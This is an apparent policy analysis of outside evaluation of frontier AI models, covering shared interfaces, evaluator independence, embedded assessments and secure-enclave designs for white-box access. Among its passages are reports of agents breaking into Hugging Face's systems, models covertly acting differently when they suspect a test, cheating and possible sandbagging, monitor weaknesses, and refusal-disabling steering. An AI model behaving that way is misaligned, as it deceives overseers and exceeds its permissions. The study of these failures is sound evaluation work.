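The lack of a standard can also hurt small companies. A company facing a $3 million compliance cost knows what it has to pay, but without a recognised route to outside evaluation, it may not find a willing evaluator at any price. Suppose a hospital group offers a contract worth $5 million a year but requires an outside evaluation. At a 60% margin, one year's profit from the contract would cover the $3 million cost of the interface, but a company with no way to get evaluated couldn't bid.

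The federal framework shows how this could happen. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit their models. They avoid the burden of review but have no clear way to obtain whatever reassurance it gives customers. A published specification with an open application process would help them, even if it cost something to meet.

This is a good reply where buyers already demand outside evaluation. Where they don't, a common interface might create the demand, because a hospital is more likely to ask for an evaluation once there is a standard way to get one. A small company that used to sell without any evaluation would then have to pay for the interface or lose the customer. Exempting companies below a certain size by law wouldn't solve this, since customers could still insist that they conform to the standard.

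## The case for agreeing access terms before technology

The third position is that the interface should wait until developers and evaluators have agreed terms on independence, access, publication and security. It appears more in what industry bodies, evaluators and governments have chosen to write down so far than in explicit arguments against an interface.

The premise for agreeing access terms first is that evaluation methods are changing too fast for a fixed specification, and there is good evidence that these methods are immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to larger systems and groups of agents. An interface designed around one model could omit the tools that agents use and the messages they send each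 other. Apollo Research's call for deeper access is another sign that evaluators' needs are changing.

### Premature standardisation

If an industry adopts a standard too early, its members build their systems around a weak design, and each of them may then find that switching costs more than it gains. Suppose twelve evaluators and six developers all use one interface when a better design appears. Switching costs each organisation three person-weeks for a new adapter, and is worth one person-week for every partner that has also switched:

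net gain = number of partners that have switched − 3

The first organisation to switch has no partners on the new design, so it loses three person-weeks. An organisation gains only if more than three of its partners have already switched, so nobody wants to go first. Yet if all 18 switched together, each evaluator would gain three person-weeks and each developer nine, a total of 90. Economists call this failure to switch excess inertia. A developer that accounted for most of the evaluators' work could get the others to follow by switching first, but the new design would then probably be its own.

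If developers ran both versions side by side, an evaluator could switch alone and get the full benefit. But every developer would have to maintain two systems, which would be hardest for the small ones.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature pressure to follow even voluntary safety standards could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But he wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products, because he thought the research could easily take decades to mature. That reasoning also supports a rough interface now. However, 18 organisations that share an interface have to coordinate every major change, while a company can revise its own commitments alone.

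Waiting probably does little harm at present, since a common interface would save at most six person-weeks across 20 pairs of developers and evaluators. A template contract might save more. If engineering takes one of the three weeks needed to connect a pair, and a template halves the other two, the template would save 20 person-weeks across 20 pairs, while the interface would save two. Nobody seems to have measured what a template would save, but under these assumptions it would save more than the interface at any number of pairs, because it doesn't require anyone to write an adapter.

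### What the existing documents settle

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to stating this position. In its August 2025 report, it favours letting evaluation science, best practice and tools advance "in parallel to longer-term standards". It also acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results difficult to compare, so it does not oppose such standards.

The report distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment, which require quite different access. To confirm a developer's results, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules. To test whether a safety claim is robust, the assessor applies its own methods. An assessor can also supplement the developer's expertise, for example by designing a test in a field the developer doesn't know well.

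Some outside evaluation needs little technology. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, an assessment that a better API would not have changed. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the level of detail in its questions and its framing.

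But the Forum leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and its report describes current practices without prescribing any. If practice develops first under these conditions, developers will largely shape it. A month later, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to the planned US testing standard. It offered its own technical reports as a record of emerging practice, so its members' practices could enter a formal standard even without a common interface.

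Evaluators have written stricter terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. It followed this with an open letter on September 18, 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

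1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to reach the company's board directly and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
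4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, physical spaces and candid private conversations with staff. Developers may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

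The fifth condition avoids the need to choose a technology. If employees get a new tool for inspecting a model, the evaluators get it too, and nobody has to revise a standard. The disadvantage is that evaluators still have to learn each company's internal systems, which differ between developers.

The letter protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to be candid with evaluators.

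Governments have also been cautious about technology. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, check automated scores against human judgements and record every change to a test. It warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A fixed interface could similarly favour whatever it can easily transmit.

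| Document | What it covers | Technology it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | Purposes and current practices of outside assessment | None |
| AEF-1, December 2025 | Conditions for independent evaluation, with a checklist | None in the independence clauses described below |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Choosing, running and documenting automated tests | None, though it mentions Inspect and Moonshot as software with ready-made benchmarks |
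| AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026 | Conditions for embedded evaluators | None, beyond access to the systems and tools that comparable senior staff use |

### AEF-1 and its critic

The open letter presents AEF-1 as an example of terms that the field should increasingly standardise and enforce, and links to early uses by METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.

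The most detailed criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members share personnel and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He focuses on these clauses:

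| Clause | What it asks | Bak-Coleman's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | Whether the developer had organisational or financial control over the evaluator | It does not bar control by a competing developer |
| 2.4 | Whether the evaluator clearly disclosed relevant conflicts of interest | The checklist misses some ties through family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | Disclosure of equity stakes in the evaluator, including a competitor's | Disclosure alone does not stop the evaluation |
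| 2.4(5) | Whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | It misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

The employment objection is convincing. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, while clause 2.4(5) covers only simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found that a member of METR's team for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the checklist's "No" for simultaneous employment was correct. He also names someone who contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI after recently leaving that company.

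But his source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. The general duty in clause 2.4 arguably covers a pending job offer, and METR did disclose this one. Its weakness is that the evaluator decides what counts as relevant. A specific question about the past four years and any current job talks would remove most of that discretion. It wouldn't have to exclude anyone, which matters because, as Tech Policy Press points out, some people with the right technical skills will come from AI companies.

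Clause 2.2 has a practical example too. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment on that basis. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 because it says frontier developers in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. It is unclear whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

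His objection about donors is harder to resolve. He argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man invests in an AI company and his charity funds the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator receives nothing from the company, but its main donor profits if the company does well. Philanthropy is one of the few alternatives to payment by developers, so a ban on such donors could leave some evaluators with no money. Requiring disclosure of such stakes seems a reasonable minimum.

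He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. This is probably true of any disclosure form, because every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has this conflict. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, because it publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and still published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews in November. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that this work began "earlier in the year", so Anthropic may have agreed to it before METR's criticism appeared. METR is also unusually well known, and a developer could stop inviting a small university group with much less attention.

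### Access and assurance

Even an independent evaluator with good access may not be able to support a strong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels to address this. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that can withstand deception.

The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator can use, while the assurance levels describe how much confidence to place in its conclusions. Access to activations, gradients and full documentation for 25 business days could qualify as AL3. But if the evaluator has only the developer's word that customers use the same model, its conclusion about the public product still depends on trusting the developer. A higher assurance level would require other evidence, such as records of which version the developer released.

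Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful now that key companies have promised access. Part of the difficulty is scientific. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from their results beyond the specific settings they tested.

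Publication is another difficulty. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, among other sensitive data, but redacted a lot from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat. He said Anthropic withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks.

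The September letter would probably allow much of this. It permits redactions that protect intellectual property and public safety if they are time-limited, and Anthropic could argue that its reasons qualify. METR would have the evidence, but readers would have to trust METR's account of it until the redactions expired.

### Compliance on paper

The main weakness of agreeing terms first is that a developer could honour them and still provide a connection that severely limits the evaluation. Suppose a contract promises black-box access for 20 business days, with full publication rights, but sets no minimum speed for the connection, and the developer limits the evaluator to 100 answers an hour. If the evaluator runs tests day and night for four weeks, it can collect 67,200 answers. That is enough to find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but it gives only a 6.5% chance of seeing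 one that occurs once in a million. The developer might have set the limit to save computing power, not to obstruct the evaluator.

Vague terms make this easier. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access, and a developer could plausibly claim that 100 answers an hour is appropriate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. One example would be a developer advertising an independent evaluation that relied on a connection this limited.

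The letter's fifth condition offers some protection. If the developer's own safety staff can collect a million answers an hour, an evaluator limited to 100 does not have equivalent access. But the condition protects only embedded evaluators, and most university groups will probably continue to work remotely.

A contract could set minimum performance without prescribing a technology. It could require a certain number of answers per hour, a record of the model version and settings behind each answer, and extra time whenever the connection fails. The evaluator could briefly test the connection on the first day, and the access period would begin only once it passed. Such a contract somewhat resembles a technical specification, but each developer could still meet it with its own software and change that software later.

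Agreeing terms first would not necessarily protect small companies either. If five organisations each embedded two people with a developer, the ten outsiders would equal 0.2% of the workforce at a company with 5,000 employees, but 20% at a company with 50. Each would need a desk, accounts and time with senior staff. The rule against other significant business with developers could also exclude a small evaluator that relies on income from selling them security tests. Strict terms could therefore entrench large developers and well-funded evaluators even if nobody standardised the technology.

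## Is incompatible technology what limits outside evaluation?

Incompatible technology is probably not the main limit for the best-known evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In February and March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, although no common interface existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have also run safety tests on each other's models, as VentureBeat reported.

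Small university groups may have more trouble with the software, but evaluators' public complaints are mostly about time, information and permission.

### What evaluators received

OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint, some technical information and a subset of OpenAI's benchmark results. For GPT-5, METR could also study the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of that reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, later said that METR had tested the gpt-5-thinking version.

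A dash in the table marks a detail missing from these accounts.

| Model | Evaluator | Version and safeguards | Reasoning traces and internal signals | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | Earlier checkpoint | – | Access began a week before release |
| o3 (2025) | Several outside assessors | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | – | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning traces | – |
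| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | – | – | Less than a week |
| Internal models of four developers (2026) | METR | Most capable internal models at the time | Raw chain of thought | Assessment window of four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Final version, and one apparently without the usual safeguards | Raw chain of thought; METR lists nothing deeper | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Before public release | – | Four business days |

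The gaps make it hard to compare results, especially where it is unclear whether the safeguards were on.

Time is the best-documented constraint on outside evaluation. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

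If setup took one of SecureBio's four days, a common interface that eliminated it would have raised the testing time from three days to four. Allowing the 20 days in AEF-1 would have raised it to 19, even without the interface. A day of setup takes up a quarter of a four-day evaluation but only a twentieth of a 20-day one, so repeated engineering does the most harm when developers allow the least time. Evaluators can do some of this work in advance if the developer's test connection resembles its public API, but they may not have long to prepare. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

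Better software is less help when evaluators lack information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on the company's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A common interface could have included a standard form for these assurances, but METR would still have had to take OpenAI's word for them.

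METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have relied even more on documents. For its 2025 pilot review, METR received an unredacted draft of an internal critique, sample data from alignment assessments and the evidence behind a decision about Claude Opus 4's autonomy. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used an unredacted sabotage risk report and other internal materials. Anthropic could share such files through almost any secure document system, so the main obstacle was getting its permission.

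### What embedded evaluators found

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that some risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its own models, which is difficult to judge from outside. In March 2026, in the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

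In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first was inadequate. But they could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

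METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions.

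METR's November assessment of the pace of AI development at Anthropic took 11 weeks. It used data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that development had become about twice as fast, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

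METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This time METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. So METR worked under very different publication rules at two companies within a few months, and a shared data format would not have made those rules more alike.

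Access to private material also helped METR question Anthropic's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

An API for querying models could not have uncovered the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, because the monitoring system is separate from the model. It also could not have established what OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident. Rerunning the model might show that it was capable of similar behaviour, but the evidence of what happened was in OpenAI's records. METR also needed staffing data and interviews for its findings at Anthropic, although an API might have let it check the benchmark scores of unreleased models itself.

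During their six days inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not send prompts to the model they were investigating, which is the most basic thing an API allows. A good embedded assessment may therefore need an interface as well as people on site.

Evaluators could do some of this work remotely if they had access to more than a model API. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could reproduce parts of its internal environment for outsiders, but evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the developer would have to keep updating it as its models, tools and permissions changed. A standard for internal logs might reduce that work, but it would have to cover a much larger and less stable set of systems than a standard for prompts and answers.

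METR took part in all of these embedded engagements, and nobody appears to have run the same assessment both on site and remotely, so it is hard to tell from these early pilots how much the evaluators gained from working on site and how much from seeing private data. Charnock and colleagues expect both to help, but they wrote their paper to argue for embedded assessments.

### The OpenAI dismissals

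OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he said OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,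 which he denied. Wang said the dismissals would make staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

On October 9, OpenAI repeated that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter on the need to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

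The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged breach, and the former employees can't disprove an accusation they say nobody has explained to them. Both sides could also be describing the same conversations, since an employee might consider a technical explanation part of the job while the company considers it an unauthorised disclosure. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would narrow that disagreement.

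Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and on November 16 its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

### The arrangements since then

The four assessors have different assignments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending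 on what each evaluation needs.

Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds an unintended way to score well). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot's terms also fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

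| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
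| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly |

The two agree most closely on escalation. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's executives can't withhold an unwelcome result from it. Both sides plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

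Critics have focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts it. This may protect employees from accidentally breaking a rule, but it also makes it harder for them to raise concerns in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet.

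Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. That seems right for Transluce, judging by its own description of its access. A common interface would not give Transluce employee-like access, because it mainly lacks permission to see more.

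Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was also discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits. METR's 11-week assessment was separate from this programme, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat.

### What a common interface would change

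A common interface would deal directly with only one of the limits on outside evaluation, although it could ease several others.

| Limit | Effect | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompatible software | Removes most of it | Evaluators could reuse their software but would still adapt tests to new kinds of model |
| Developers' willingness | Leaves it alone | A developer could still refuse access or withhold particular signals |
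| Security | Could reduce it | Developers could check one design instead of several, if they trusted it |
| Contracts | Leaves them alone | The parties still have to agree on publication, redactions and liability |
| Time | Reduces the pressure slightly | Setup would be faster, but developers would still set deadlines |
| Staff | Reduces the shortage slightly | Engineers would have more time for testing, but interviews would take as long as before |
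| Money | Reduces costs slightly | Evaluators would still have to pay salaries, and someone would have to pay for computing |

Saving staff time could matter more than the table suggests. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In the earlier integration example, each connection took three person-weeks, as long as METR's employee spent on the whole March assessment at Anthropic. If each connection does take that long, avoiding one could free enough time for another small assessment.

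Security is harder to classify because it overlaps with developers' willingness to grant access. Charnock and colleagues note that remote evaluations often expose login credentials over the internet, and that stolen access could help an attacker copy a model's weights or disable its safety controls. The concern may grow as models become more capable. OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. But a developer could also cite security when it was really worried about embarrassment, and an evaluator would have trouble telling the difference. The recommendation that developers explain every refusal would help if the evaluator could publish the explanation or at least take it to the board.

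Developers also have a legal reason to hesitate, because an evaluator's records can become evidence in court. In one case, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer that accepts them takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before publication. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them block the least flattering reports, which the public most needs to see.

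The cost of computing can limit outside evaluation even when nobody charges a fee. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its work with developers, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens. A common interface could make each test easier to set up, but an evaluator without enough computing power would still have to run fewer tests.

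### Measuring the delays

Evaluators and developers could largely settle the question by logging their hours and delays across many engagements. Each log would separate software work from contract negotiations, security checks, waiting for permission, and shortages of staff or computing power. It would also list the requests the developer refused and the tests the evaluator dropped as a result, because a refusal can ruin an evaluation even if it takes only five minutes.

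Hours alone would be misleading, so the logs would need start and end dates. Suppose a contract takes six weeks, a security review four and the software two. The delay before testing depends on whether these happen one after another or at the same time:

one after another: 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 weeks

at the same time: the longest of 6, 4 and 2 = 6 weeks

An interface that eliminated the software work would let testing start two weeks earlier in the first case and no earlier in the second, though it would save the engineers time in both.

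The logs would also have to include evaluators who gave up. If a small university group never approaches a developer because it can't afford the integration work, a study of completed evaluations would miss the problem that a common interface is supposed to solve. Researchers could ask such groups which developers they wanted to work with and what stopped them.

A small trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit 40 pairs of developers and evaluators that had not worked together before, randomly give 20 of the pairs a ready-made adapter, and compare how many days each group spent testing. If the pairs with the adapter gained several days of testing, or if small evaluators completed assessments they would otherwise have abandoned, incompatible technology would be a serious limit. If they saved two days of programming but then waited a month for a signature, a template contract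 would help more.

Some of the necessary records will soon exist. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. SecureBio applies principles based on AEF-1 to all its model assessments, and its disclosure for GPT-6 Astra recorded how much time OpenAI had agreed to give and how much it gave. Adding the hours and dates for each cause of delay would take little extra work.

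## Can one interface give deep access without exposing the model?

A log of refused requests would probably include many for internal signals, the values a model computes on the way to an answer. Developers fear that evaluators who can see inside a model might copy it or learn how to disable its safeguards. A common interface for deep access would need to address both risks in a way that several competing developers accept, which is much harder than agreeing on a prompt format.

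### Why evaluators want to see inside

Models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, calls evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, which an evaluator with the raw text can see. But when Anthropic analysed its Mythos Preview model, it found stated awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unstated awareness, visible only in the model's internals, at 6.5%.

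To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model suspected it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first experiment, an evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning would have reported the 13.2% rate, which is little more than half the rate without the suspicion.

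That experiment required control over the model's text but no access to its activations. Anthropic's own tests provide more support for giving evaluators that access. In those tests, suppressing internal representations of evaluation awareness led to some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's staff for such tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need them.

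A simple version of the test works like this. The evaluator runs some prompts that look like tests and some that look like ordinary use, records the activations at one layer of the network, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation on test-like prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

The result, v, is a list of numbers that represents the difference between a test and ordinary use. To score a new answer, the evaluator multiplies each number in the answer's activation by the matching number in v and adds up the products. A high score suggests that the model recognises a test. The evaluator can also subtract the v component from the activations as the model runs and check whether the model then behaves worse.

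The calculation uses thousands of activations, but the evaluator needs only a few percentages for the report. If the calculation ran somewhere the evaluator couldn't see, the developer would have much less to fear.

### What internal signals can leak

Suppose an interface shows the numbers that enter and leave one linear step of a model. That step multiplies its input x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

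If x and y each contain 8,000 numbers, W contains 64 million weights. Each pair of x and y gives 8,000 equations, so 8,000 independent pairs are enough to solve for every weight, apart from rounding errors. Each token provides one pair, so a few dozen pages of text would probably be enough. Many tools for inspecting models read activations between whole layers, where the calculation is more complicated, so a real attack would be harder. Still, a developer has good reason to refuse unlimited access to raw activations.

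Limiting how much data an evaluator can take out helps a great deal. A model with 80 layers, 8,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number produces 1.28 megabytes of activations for every token. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would produce 1.28 terabytes, more than the 744 gigabytes needed to store the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model at one byte each. If the developer allowed only 10 megabytes to leave, the evaluator could take at most 0.0013% of those weights, but would still have ample room for results such as a few percentages.

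A limit on output size still lets small secrets through. The length of an activation reveals the network's width, and the number of layers reveals its depth. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Hurel and colleagues also list model manipulation and weaponisation among the risks of outside access. For example, an evaluator might find a direction like v that switches off a model's refusals, which would be useful to anyone who later stole the weights. A secure interface therefore needs rules about the content of its outputs as well as their size.

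### The design from ICML 2026

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a design with three main parts: a secure enclave, a standard way to request internal signals and a controlled exit for the results.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that stays in the hardware. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic notes that the chip also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, so nobody can monitor or alter a running program. This protects the model, but it also prevents anyone from attaching an inspection tool later, so both sides have to approve the tool as part of the software before the enclave starts.

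They then need proof that the enclave is running the software they approved, which attestation provides. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how the chip builds up a record while the system starts. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software and combines it with the record so far:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of software)

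A change to any piece changes the final record. The chip signs the record with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The evaluator sends a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If the record matches the expected value, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Software for the whole route has been scarce. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, found no ready-made code for protecting data all the way from a laptop to a cloud GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models), so the group built its own.

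Next comes the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which gives the evaluator analytical signals without revealing the weights. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has described a similar architecture that offers four kinds of access:

- copying activations
- changing them while the model runs, known as steering
- recording which specialised parts of the network process each token
- calculating input gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the result

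In the evaluation-awareness test, the evaluator would name a layer and submit the two sets of prompts. Software inside the enclave would calculate v, score the answers and repeat the test with v removed. The enclave's egress controls would then let the percentages out but keep the activations inside.

An interface that keeps the weights and activations off an evaluator's computers could help small evaluators, because the developer would have less reason to demand expensive security at the evaluator's office.

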